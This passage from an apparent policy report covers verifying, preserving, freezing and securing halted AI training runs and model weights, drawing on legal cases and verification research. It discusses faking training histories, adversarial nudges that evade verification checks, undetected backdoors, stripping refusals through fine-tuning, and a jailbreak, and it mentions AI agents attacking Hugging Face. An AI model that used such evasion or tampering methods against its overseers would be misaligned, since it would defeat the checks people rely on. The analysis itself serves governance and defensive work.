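If the weights moved a distance of about 10 and the inspector's result is 0.1 away from the saved checkpoint, the error is about 1%. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a limit based on how much honest repeats differ. If the developer had copied W₁ and called it W₂, the inspector's result would differ from the saved checkpoint by the full distance that real training moves the weights.

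Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less compute, so an inspector can apply it to every segment. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this by subtracting the model's error on the training text from its average error on text it has never seen. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text, then slowly fade. If it doesn't jump, the developer probably didn't train on the text when it claimed to. They estimate that running their tests on 1% of the data in each segment would take 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

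A test of this method used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over 18,000 steps. The method detected a fake history that joined two different runs, and another with invented checkpoints calculated by blending two real ones. It couldn't detect extra data that the developer had left out of the transcript, because the inspector didn't know which text to test. Rerunning the affected segment of training did reveal that data.

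A dishonest developer might also invent a different dataset that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing any part of the dataset then reshuffles all of it, so the developer can't easily work backwards from the weights it wants to explain.

### How many checkpoints an inspector needs

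Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the number of segments to repeat. If a developer fabricated a share s of the run and the inspector repeats k randomly chosen segments, the chance of missing every fabricated one is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With 10% of the run fabricated, ten checks would miss the fraud up to 35% of the time, and 29 checks less than 5% of the time.

In the experiments, 31% to 49% of runs passed ten checks when the developer had fabricated 10% of the run, and none passed when it had fabricated half. One run passed because the inspector had drawn a partly genuine segment, which the formula doesn't allow for. The models had at most 500,000 weights, so these results are stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for the method working on a frontier model.

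For the 60-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier cost example, the cost of an inspection depends on how many checkpoints survive:

| One checkpoint kept every | Checkpoints | Storage per month | Repeating 29 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8,640 | $2.8 million | $604,000 |
| Hour | 1,440 | $464,000 | $3.6 million |
| Day | 60 | $19,000 | $87 million |

With only 60 segments to choose from, 23 checks would give the same confidence but would still cost $69 million. Hourly checkpoints seem like a reasonable compromise, since repeating 29 segments would cost about 2% as much as the original run. The inspector could use fewer than 50,000 chips if the model fit in a smaller cluster's memory, but the work would take longer.

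After an unplanned halt, investigators can use only the checkpoints the developer saved. If the developer keeps only its last three checkpoints, investigators can repeat just the two segments of training between them. If the provider preserves only the newest checkpoint, they can test the model's abilities but can't repeat any of the recorded training. Where possible, the provider should keep at least two neighbouring checkpoints, along with the code, settings and data used for the training between them.

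### What re-running can miss

A developer that tampers with one short segment of training will probably escape random checks. With hourly checkpoints and 29 checks, the chance of picking that segment is about 2%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, which may need only a small amount of extra data. Re-running segments would therefore do little to help the music publisher, which would do better to prompt the preserved model with its song titles and check the output.

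The full protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The model produces much of the training data as it attempts tasks, so the developer can't fix the order of the data in advance. This is a serious limitation now that developers such as OpenAI do large amounts of reinforcement learning.

Inspectors can also set the limit for honest differences too high. Su and colleagues tested an attacker who adds nudges to the training, each just small enough to pass. When they checked the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B by comparing weights after every step, none of the attacks succeeded, but all of them did when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

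Their own method compares gradients instead of weights, and it blocked every attack in the same test. They first measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten types of GPU, then rejected anything well outside that range. When the checkers repeated 5% of the training, the method added 14.3% to the computation. But the test of this overhead trained only about 25 million of the model's weights, and the method requires the honest range to be known before training begins. An investigator who arrives after a sudden halt would have to establish that range then, if the evidence allowed it.

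Identical results would remove the need for a limit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The method does the calculations at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results and records borderline rounding decisions for a second machine repeating the training to follow. The largest model tested had 117 million weights. A developer would have to use the method from the start of training.

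*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running as a way to verify practically all properties of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data, if the data-centre operator sends the whole transcript to a data centre that both sides trust. The report rates snapshots by individual chips as moderately feasible within one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds conditions that would make a false history harder to construct. For example, the data order would have to be provably random, and the checkpoints would have to improve at the rate researchers expect for the amount of computing.

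A developer has to meet most of these conditions from the first day of training. If it didn't, rerunning a segment of training can still show that the declared data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but it can't rule out that the developer constructed the whole history to fit.

### Preservation requests in the US

The US government can require many providers to preserve files before it has a court order. Section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code applies to providers of communication services and of "remote computing", which probably includes public cloud companies. If a government body asks, the provider must take "all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession", according to the official text on GovInfo. It must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request.

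A § 2703(f) preservation request covers only material that already exists, according to the USENIX training slide *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*. That is enough for a halted run, which produces no new checkpoints. According to the same slide, the government must still meet the usual legal standards before it can receive what the provider has preserved.

Suppose, as in the earlier AWS example, that the provider suspends a developer on March 1 and may end the contract on March 31. If the government sends a request on March 5, the provider must keep the existing files until June 3, even if the contract ends first. A renewal extends the deadline to September 1. The developer gets some protection against deletion but no right to download anything. The subsection doesn't cover who pays for the storage, how securely the provider must keep the files or whether the customer may keep using them.

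Under section 2704 of the same title, the government can also include an order for a backup copy in a subpoena or court order, and the provider must make the copy within two business days without first telling the customer, according to the text on CounselStack. The customer is told later and has 14 days to challenge the government's demand, according to Justia's 2014 edition of the section. But section 2704 covers the contents of electronic communications, and it isn't clear that model weights qualify.

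A private party can't use either procedure. The music publisher would have to ask a court to order preservation, preferably before the provider's contractual retention period runs out.

### May the provider hand the weights over?

Preserving a file and disclosing it are separate steps. Section 2702 generally prohibits a public remote computing service from knowingly disclosing the contents of a customer's communications. The ban also covers contents "created by means of computer processing of communications" that the customer sent electronically, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 2702*.

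One plausible argument is that the ban covers weights because the customer sends its code and data to the provider over a network, and the provider's machines process them to produce the weights. The opposing argument is that a training dataset isn't a "communication" in the ordinary sense, so nothing computed from it is either. The first reading seems to fit the law's wording about computer processing better, while the second may fit its focus on private messages. A provider that wants to avoid liability would be wise to assume the ban applies until a court decides otherwise.

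The contract could affect the answer. Carlton Fields' *Uncertainty in the Cloud*, a 2012 law-firm article, explains that the protection depends on the provider not being authorized to access the contents to provide services other than storage or processing. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave limits access tightly enough to meet this condition comfortably. CoreWeave's public terms are looser, so a customer on those terms might have a weaker case.

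A different rule applies to logs. Carlton Fields notes that a provider may give records other than contents to anyone except a government body. Unless its contract forbids it, a provider could therefore give a customer's usage records to the publisher's lawyers, but it would generally need a legal demand or an exception to give them to a regulator. PolicyRisk's *§2702 Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a summary last updated in April 2026, still describes restrictions on both contents and records.

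The customer's consent is often the simplest exception. A developer that wants to clear its name after a false alarm can let the provider show the checkpoint to an investigator. If the developer refuses, the investigator needs a warrant or another suitable order, and the provider should keep the files intact in the meantime.

### A fixed retention period

US law already has an automatic preservation rule for one kind of evidence. A provider that reports child sexual abuse material to the national CyberTipline must preserve the contents of the report for one year. Congress set that period in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (May 2024).

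The rule, in section 2258A of title 18, is more detailed than the one on preservation requests. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the report itself counts as the request, so the police don't have to send another. The provider must store the files securely and follow a cybersecurity framework from the US standards agency NIST. It must also limit who can access them, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a later version. The provider may choose to keep the files longer.

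This duty wouldn't normally preserve a model. If a provider found and reported illegal images in a training dataset, the duty would cover the reported material, but probably not the weights trained on it. Lawmakers could still use the same structure for halted training runs, with a clear event that triggers preservation, a fixed period and a security standard.

The 90-day period in section 2703(f) would be a better starting point for preserving weights than a default of one year, with an extension if an investigator can explain what the checkpoint might prove. A year seems too long because, although storage would cost little, the provider would have to guard a valuable model throughout, and many halts will turn out to be billing disputes or mistakes.

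### How to handle the files

The provider should first switch off anything that deletes files automatically, such as a rule that removes old checkpoints after a week. It should then calculate a hash of every file before anyone opens or moves it. One machine reading a gigabyte per second would need about four hours to hash a 14 TB checkpoint, and 100 such machines could finish in under three minutes.

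A checkpoint may consist of thousands of pieces, so it helps to combine their hashes. Nguyen and colleagues use a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash covers the whole checkpoint. If there are 4,096 pieces, 12 other hashes are enough to prove that a particular piece belongs to the checkpoint. An expert could then check one part of the model without receiving the rest.

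Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the files since the provider calculated the hashes, but not that the files were genuine before that. The provider controlled the disks and may be a party to the dispute. Su and colleagues designed their system around a provider that might secretly cut corners or alter the model. A developer could reasonably worry about the same thing if, as in the SpaceX example, the provider is also a competitor.

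The provider should therefore send the hashes to the customer and to an independent party on the day of the halt. If the customer has last night's checkpoint stored elsewhere, it can immediately check that copy against the provider's hashes. Records made before the dispute are even better. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that records hashes and digital signatures while a model is training, so that a later check can reveal tampering. The prototype handles fairly simple models for tables and images, but hashing works the same way for models of any size.

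After that, the provider should make a read-only copy and leave it unchanged. Investigators can work on a second copy, since loading a model and training it further would change the files. A log should record everyone who opens or copies either version, with the time and the reason, and ideally the provider's ordinary administrators couldn't edit it. The provider should also keep the configuration, the global file and a record of the software versions, so that an expert can load the checkpoint later.

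The preservation order or agreement needs an end date. On that date, the provider should return or delete the evidence copies unless a court or the parties have extended the period. Without one, the copies may stay on the disks for years because nobody feels responsible for removing them, and thieves will have more time to find them.

### Cost, secrecy and overreach

Storage is cheap, so cost is a poor reason to refuse to preserve one or two checkpoints, though it is a better reason to object to preserving all 8,640. Examining the checkpoints also costs money, and Choi and colleagues note that an inspector may be unable to get the type of hardware the developer used. They suggest that the developer could repeat a segment of training on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the inspector has a much shorter stretch to check. A customer that has lost access to its cluster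 couldn't do this unless the provider let it back in.

Confidentiality is harder to protect. To repeat a segment, the inspector needs the weights, the code and some of the training data, which may be the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume the inspector can keep those secrets, and Su and colleagues don't provide a way to keep data private during a dispute. Shavit proposes using a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would load the files there, the inspector's program would check them against the earlier hashes, and only the result would leave the cluster. He admits that such clusters could be quite hard to maintain. For a single lawsuit, a court could perhaps manage with a neutral expert and a few machines, at least if the question is only whether the model can reproduce a song.

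Investigators may also ask providers to preserve far too much. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, objects that investigators regularly use section 2703(f) to make providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts in case the contents prove useful, and often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant. It argues that the US Constitution already covers emergencies, because the government can seize material without a warrant if it has probable cause and the evidence would probably disappear while it applied for one.

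A halted run may fit that exception better than an ordinary email account does, since the contract can allow the provider to delete the files within weeks. But the government would still need probable cause, and a provider's automated alarm might not be enough to establish it. A request would do less harm if it were limited to one run, a range of dates and the checkpoints needed for a particular question, leaving the developer's other projects alone. If the provider preserves a copy instead of locking the original, the developer can keep working, unless there is a separate reason for a freeze.

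Encrypted files are the most awkward case. If only the customer holds the key, the provider can preserve the checkpoint but nobody else can test it. The files still show when the customer saved them. They also prevent the customer from later passing off a different checkpoint as the original, because investigators can decrypt the preserved copy with the customer's key and compare the two.

If the checkpoints are encrypted, the provider has to preserve access to the key as carefully as the files. If the key is in the provider's own key service, closing the customer's account could make the files permanently unreadable. If the customer holds the key, investigators need its cooperation or a court order, and whether a court can compel someone to hand over a key depends on the country and the circumstances. If the customer has destroyed the only key, the key service's log, if there is one, may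 be more useful evidence than the unreadable files, because it could show who destroyed the key and whether they did it before or after the halt.

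## Should the customer get the weights back, or should they be frozen?

A provider that keeps a copy of the checkpoint as evidence could also send one to the customer, or it could freeze the files so that nobody may run, copy or move them. The choice depends largely on the purpose of the halt. If the provider only wants to stop dealing with the customer, the customer can take its files and leave. But when a government wants nobody to continue training the model, handing over the checkpoint could let the customer resume training elsewhere.

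### The case for returning the files

The simplest argument for returning the weights is that they belong to the customer. The cloud contracts compared earlier all leave ownership with the customer, and the provider holds the weights only to supply its service. The provider can withdraw its chips, refuse further business and sue over unpaid bills without keeping the checkpoint.

The halt may also be a mistake, and mistaken halts could easily outnumber correct ones if most customers follow the rules. Suppose providers monitor 1,000 large training runs, 20 of which are illegal, using a test that is right 95% of the time for legal and illegal runs alike. The test would catch 19 of the illegal runs and flag 49 of the 980 legal ones, so about 72% of the halted customers would have done nothing wrong. A human check before each halt would help, but the provider usually can't see what the customer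 is training.

Withholding a customer's files also harms the customer before anyone has decided whether it broke a rule. In the earlier cost example, idle machines cost $3 million a day. A small developer could run out of money before it wins its appeal.

The provider has good reason to wait if an intruder may control the customer's account, because reopening the storage would then give the intruder the weights. It should first confirm whom it is dealing with, ideally through people it already knows at the customer. That might take a few days, but it is very unlikely to take months.

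### The case for a freeze

The main argument against returning a checkpoint is that it is portable. Seferis and Fist (2026) note in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that a developer can continue training a partly trained model with another provider. If the first provider returns the checkpoint, the halt may therefore delay the run only until the developer finds new chips. This matters little in a billing dispute, but a great deal if a regulator stopped the run because the developer had no licence or because tests suggested that the model was dangerous. A regulator can lift a freeze at any time, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of the files after they are returned.

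How much a freeze achieves depends on the customer's backups. In the cost example, freezing the only copy on day 60 would cost the developer $180 million of training. A developer with last night's checkpoint stored elsewhere would lose less than a day's progress. Frontier developers, whose models would worry a regulator most, probably keep the best backups.

To stop a developer with good backups, the government would have to order the developer not to use any copy. If it trusts the developer to obey, it has less need to freeze the provider's copy as well. Freezing the provider's copy therefore helps most when the developer has no recent copy of its own and is either likely to ignore an order or beyond the government's reach.

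### What happened when providers cut off other customers

As far as public records show, no one has tested these arguments on a half-trained model, but providers have cut off customers that stored other kinds of data with them.

On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. AWS had been complaining for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. It promised to preserve all of Parler's data and help Parler move to its own servers. According to Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), the company disabled only the services that made the site publicly available and never closed the account. This is AWS's own version of events, but it is consistent with the fact that by April Parler had been running on other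 companies' infrastructure for months.

Parler asked a court to restore the service, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later, finding that another clause let AWS suspend or terminate the contract immediately (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). She also noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of the harm. AWS's current terms, described earlier, are somewhat more generous.

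A developer whose provider was withholding its only checkpoint might do better on that last point, because AWS's standard terms exclude compensation for the value of lost content. The developer would still have to show that the provider had probably broken the contract, which Parler couldn't do. The judge didn't have to decide whether a provider may withhold a customer's data, since AWS had offered to help Parler move its data.

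The next dispute began with US sanctions on Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch lender owned mainly by Russia's Alfa Bank. The bank went bankrupt on April 22, 2022. Microsoft had cut off its systems eight days earlier, according to VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a Dutch legal briefing. The trustees who took over needed the bank's emails and records to find out what it owned and owed.

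Microsoft argued that it shouldn't have to risk breaking sanctions law, and that the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exemption. *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023) explains why the Amsterdam court disagreed. The judge thought an exemption would take months, while thousands of creditors were waiting, and that Microsoft was unlikely to be breaking the sanctions by helping court-appointed trustees. On May 3, he ordered Microsoft to grant access within 48 hours and forbade it to delete anything. If it didn't comply, it would have to pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million.

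VBK suggests that Microsoft may have waited for a court order so that it could justify itself to the authorities afterwards. If so, a fast court procedure would help providers as well as customers. According to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw its storage services, then quickly co-operated with the trustees. Computable, however, reported that Amazon had also cut the bank off.

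CargoLogicAir, a British freight airline with links to Russia, entered administration in November 2022, after sanctions had blocked access to its electronic records. According to FlightGlobal, its administrators said Microsoft had permanently deleted the records and couldn't restore them. The administrators needed the financial data to collect money customers owed the airline, and said they might bring a claim against Microsoft.

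In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the EU sanctioned it over its Russian ownership. Thyagarajan (2025) reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara complained it couldn't reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences. The Delhi High Court gave Microsoft formal notice of the case on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services on July 30, just before the hearing, so the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful. WorldECR (2025) reported that neither American nor Indian law had required the suspension, and ThePrint quoted Nayara's statement that its data was intact.

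| Customer | Reason for the cut-off | What happened to the data | How access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Breach of terms | Preserved, with an offer of help to move it | AWS reports that it left the account open |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | US and EU sanctions | Preserved | A court ordered access 19 days after the cut-off |
| CargoLogicAir | Sanctions | Permanently deleted, according to the administrators | It didn't |
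| Nayara Energy | EU sanctions | Intact, according to Nayara | Microsoft restored it two days after the court's notice |

In each case the provider itself decided to cut off the customer, even where sanctions prompted the decision. AWS could let Parler leave with its data because it only wanted to stop hosting the site, but a regulator that halts a dangerous training run would also want to prevent the run from continuing elsewhere.

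Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees and Nayara regained access only after going to court. An early order against deletion, like the one in Amsterdam, might also have saved CargoLogicAir's records, if they still existed when the administrators took over. We can't tell from these four disputes how often providers return data voluntarily, since customers have little reason to publicise an orderly return.

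### How weights differ from business records

A checkpoint is more like a piece of equipment than a business record, because whoever receives it can run the model or train it further. Business records mostly describe what a company has already done. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022) lists emails, spreadsheets, committee reports and board minutes among the files that the trustees were due to see. A copy of the files helped the trustees wind up the bank but didn't put it back in business. A judge who orders a provider to return a bank's emails within 48 hours might sensibly take longer over a model that could help people break into computers.

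Access to weights is often less urgent than access to a company's working data. Nayara told the court that its staff couldn't reach the emails and data they needed for daily operations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A developer whose training run is stopped can often keep serving its finished models, at least if they run in a different account. It may still suffer enormous losses, mostly of money and time.

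Laws written for business records may not cover weights either. The Amsterdam ruling relied on article 105b of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which requires anyone who holds a bankrupt company's administrative records in the course of their work to hand them to the trustees. Cloud companies must comply too and can't withhold the records over unpaid bills. Invoices for a training cluster would clearly count as administrative records, and the run's logs might. The weights are more like stock that the trustees want to sell, so a provider could argue that the article doesn't cover the weights.

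### When returning the files may be illegal

Sanctions commonly freeze the assets of the people and companies they name. Someone else may hold a frozen asset but generally needs a licence to hand it over. A provider that sent a checkpoint to a developer under sanctions could therefore break the law, even though the developer owns the files. It isn't certain that weights count as property under these rules, but a cautious provider would assume they do.

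The provider might also worry that storing the files is a forbidden service, which would give it a reason to delete them. Any licence should therefore cover storing the files as well as returning them.

The Amsterdam ruling would be of limited help to a developer under sanctions. The case involved court-appointed trustees who had promised to take the sanctions into account as far as possible. A developer that wanted a valuable model for its own use would have a weaker case. Wessels is also uneasy about the ruling, because trustees who get involved in a breach of sanctions can become offenders themselves. He argues that lawmakers should state openly whether sanctions take priority over creditors' interests.

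Export controls restrict where certain goods, software and technology may go, and who may receive them. They can stop a provider from returning weights even when the customer isn't under sanctions. If US rules required a licence to export a particular model, a provider in Texas would need one to send the checkpoint to a customer in France. Giving it to a French engineer at the customer's California office could also require a licence, because US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

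A contract could at least settle who applies for the licence. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) recommends that customers buying AI services ask their supplier to identify the applicable export controls and obtain the permits. A developer could ask its cloud provider for a similar promise covering the return of its checkpoints. Bristows expects such terms only in large or strategic deals, and a frontier training contract would be both large and strategic.

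### The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic launched them. The directive concerned access to the finished models, not a halted training run, and Anthropic never lost control of the weights. The case still shows how quickly such an order can arrive and how many people it can affect.

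Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) dates the order to 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the US, from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

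Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

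Both grounds drew criticism. Harvard Law Review called the choice of regulation odd because the regulation deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the Act requires before it controls a new technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the department stretched technology-transfer laws to cover merely using a model.

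That last objection would be much weaker for a checkpoint. It's debatable whether Anthropic exports anything when a user sends questions to Claude, because the user never receives the weights. But a provider that sends a foreign customer 14 TB of weights and optimizer state has clearly transferred something. A similar order covering a halted run might be easier to defend in court than the one Anthropic received.

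If an order like this covered a half-trained model, an American developer could lawfully get its files back and still have to keep its foreign engineers away from them. If those engineers had built the training software, the run might not resume for some time.

The dispute began with a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Wheatley (2026) reports in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow weakness. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had first asked the company to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined. Wheatley also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive alerted officials after his researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. If that report is right, a cloud provider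 such as Amazon can help bring about a government order against its customer without using its contractual powers.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. It first authorised Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5 in part, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). A few days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. The withdrawal also covered deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), so Anthropic's foreign staff could use the models again. Anthropic was able to begin restoring access the next day because the order had left the weights intact. But withdrawing the letter didn't repeal the law behind it, so the department could send another about a different model.

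### Return after a cure period

A provider could keep the files intact for a set time while the customer fixes the problem (a "cure period"), then return them. This suits a late payment, a hacked account or a missing licence. The provider should return the files as soon as the customer has fixed the problem, even if the cure period has weeks left. A long cure period protects the files, but it can be expensive for a customer with a large idle cluster.

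Sanctions sometimes come with a similar wind-down period, in which companies may lawfully finish their dealings with the target. Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees argued that Microsoft had a month from April 6 to end its service, but Microsoft stopped after about a week. (Wessels also dates the US listing to April 6, although GTR puts it in mid-April.) A month would be ample time to copy a checkpoint, if the wind-down licence allows the customer to receive it.

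A cure period doesn't help if the objection is to the model itself. A developer can pay a bill or apply for a licence, but may not be able to remove a dangerous ability from a half-trained model to a regulator's satisfaction, particularly without access to the files.

### Return of the data and code without the weights

The provider could instead return what the customer brought, mainly the training data and code, and freeze what the run produced, including the partly trained model. The customer could then work on other projects or start again. A customer without a backup would still lose all the training it had paid for.

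The provider may struggle to separate the files, particularly if the customer has encrypted them. It would probably need a list from the customer, and an independent expert to check the list if the two sides don't trust each other. It would also have to decide what to do about the optimizer state. Freezing that alone would achieve little, since the customer could still run the model and probably continue training it.

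Dividing the files this way makes sense if the regulator is concerned about the particular model, for example because tests found a dangerous ability. It makes less sense if the developer only lacked a licence for a run of that size. The developer could use the code and data to train the same model again, and the regulator would have to stop that run too. If the data itself is illegal, the provider can't return it either.

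### A time-limited freeze with review

A short freeze allows time to find out why the run was halted before the files leave the provider. It needs a deadline, because the party that wants the freeze often loses little while it lasts. It also needs a reviewer other than the provider. Amazon Web Services told Congress that the staff who handle abuse reports also consider what customers submit in response to a suspension. That arrangement may be acceptable for a website with prohibited posts, but not for a frontier training run, especially if the provider competes with its customer.

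Two weeks seems a reasonable initial length for a freeze. The court ruled on Parler's request in ten days, and the Amsterdam court ruled 11 days after the bank's bankruptcy. These judges only had to interpret contracts and weigh the risk of a sanctions breach, while a judge considering a freeze might need an expert to test the model. If so, the judge could extend the freeze for another two weeks, provided the authority explains what it is testing and why it needs longer. The machines may stand idle during the freeze, so a government that turns out to be wrong should arguably compensate the customer.

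The reviewer should ask for the specific legal ground for the freeze and for evidence that returning this model would cause irreversible harm. The reviewer should also ask whether the customer has another copy, because freezing the provider's copy achieves little unless the order covers the other one too. If the customer has no other copy, the freeze may be effective, but it also harms the customer most, so the reviewer should expect better evidence.

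It is harder to settle what should happen if the deadline passes without a decision, but returning the weights automatically seems better than extending the freeze. An automatic extension would let a busy authority keep a lawful model locked up just by doing nothing. Automatic return could release a dangerous model that the authority can't get back, but most halts will probably turn out to involve bills, security alarms or mistakes, and an authority with real evidence of danger should be able to ask a judge for two more weeks. A return that would breach sanctions or export controls would have to wait for a licence in any case.

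## Does deletion remove the danger of weights left behind?

Any freeze, cure period or preservation request leaves the weights on the provider's disks for weeks or months, and someone could steal them in the meantime. The provider could guard against theft by deleting any copy that nobody needs, but deletion is harder in a cloud than on a single computer, and it cannot be undone if the halt turns out to be a mistake.

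### An account that nobody is watching

A cloud provider and its customer normally share responsibility for security. The provider protects the building, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer decides who may log in and watches for anything odd, such as a contractor downloading a checkpoint at three in the morning. If the provider blocks the account, the customer's security staff can't read the access logs, see any new alerts, change a password or withdraw the contractor's permission.

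The provider may not take over this work. It doesn't know which downloads are normal for this customer, and its contract may not require it to find out. A customer would struggle to show that AWS's general promise to protect customer content includes watching one particular folder. Each side could easily assume the other is monitoring the downloads.

The risk of theft depends largely on how the provider blocks the account. If it refuses every request, a thief with a stolen password can't get in, and the files may be safer than before. If it blocks only staff logins, the credentials used by evaluation servers, backup scripts and monitoring tools may keep working, and an intruder whose activity caused the suspension may already have copied one. Insolvency makes this worse, because the people who knew which credentials existed may have lost their jobs.

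A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 2 TB of 16-bit weights in the earlier example in 27 minutes. Copying them at a hundredth of that speed would take about two days and be less likely to attract attention.

### What a thief would get

A half-trained model can be closer to the finished one than the name suggests, because training brings diminishing returns. DeepMind researchers published a formula in 2022, with their Chinchilla model, that predicts a language model's error from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D it has trained on:

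error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For a model with a trillion weights, the formula predicts an error of 1.81 after 15 trillion tokens and 1.83 after half that many. These numbers are only a rough guide because the researchers fitted the formula to much smaller models. A real halfway checkpoint would also do somewhat worse than predicted, since developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Small differences in error can also correspond to larger differences in ability.

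Developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests only after the first stage of training, so a checkpoint from that stage has not learned to refuse. It also tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so a thief would need to do some fine-tuning to make it convenient to use. A theft may be most dangerous during the later reinforcement learning, when the model has most of its abilities but may not have finished its safety training.

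The missing safety training matters less with a skilled thief than with someone who would simply load the model and use it, such as a curious administrator. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from finished open models with a small amount of fine-tuning, and a skilled thief could do the same. Many safeguards also aren't in the weights. The protections in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include separate programs that screen what passes between users and the model, and those programs stay behind when someone takes the weights.

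The developer may also not have tested the checkpoint for dangerous abilities yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. A sudden halt could come before any such test, leaving the provider to decide how heavily to guard a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

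### Outsiders, insiders and governments

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the best-known scale for weight security in a 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation. They defined five levels of security to match five levels of attacker ability. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states even when theft is a top priority for them. The study covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

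The study's estimates of what each type of attacker can do may already be too low. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how much AI models can already contribute to an attack.

Anthropic's statements suggest that developers are well short of RAND's level 5. In May 2025 its baseline standard was security that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", and its next standard up was meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state. By July 2026 it had promised to maintain or improve on the higher standard. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, it recommended that the industry reach roughly level 4, but said it couldn't commit to its industry recommendations unilaterally. It also planned research into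 resisting "the world's best-resourced attackers", presumably because it couldn't yet do so reliably.

Cloud providers generally publish audits of their overall security, not ratings on RAND's scale, so a customer can't easily tell whether its weights are safer with the provider or on its own machines.

An administrator at the provider who can use the encryption key could copy the weights or run the model on spare chips without breaking in, and a customer that has lost its access logs would be unlikely to notice. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including their own chief executive. A developer can't impose such controls on another company's employees, but holding the encryption key itself would stop most of them from reading stored files.

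A government with authority over the data centre can order the provider to hand over the files, or send officers to take the disks. RAND's security levels measure how well a system resists attack, so they are of little use if the provider obeys an order. A customer-held encryption key helps, unless the same government can compel the customer to give it up. Deletion protects the weights from a later seizure, but a provider that deletes files after the government has demanded them may be committing a crime.

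### From a deleted file to an empty disk

When someone deletes a file, the storage system usually just removes it from an index and marks the space as free. The data stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. The provider also has to find and delete the replicas, backups and snapshots described earlier.

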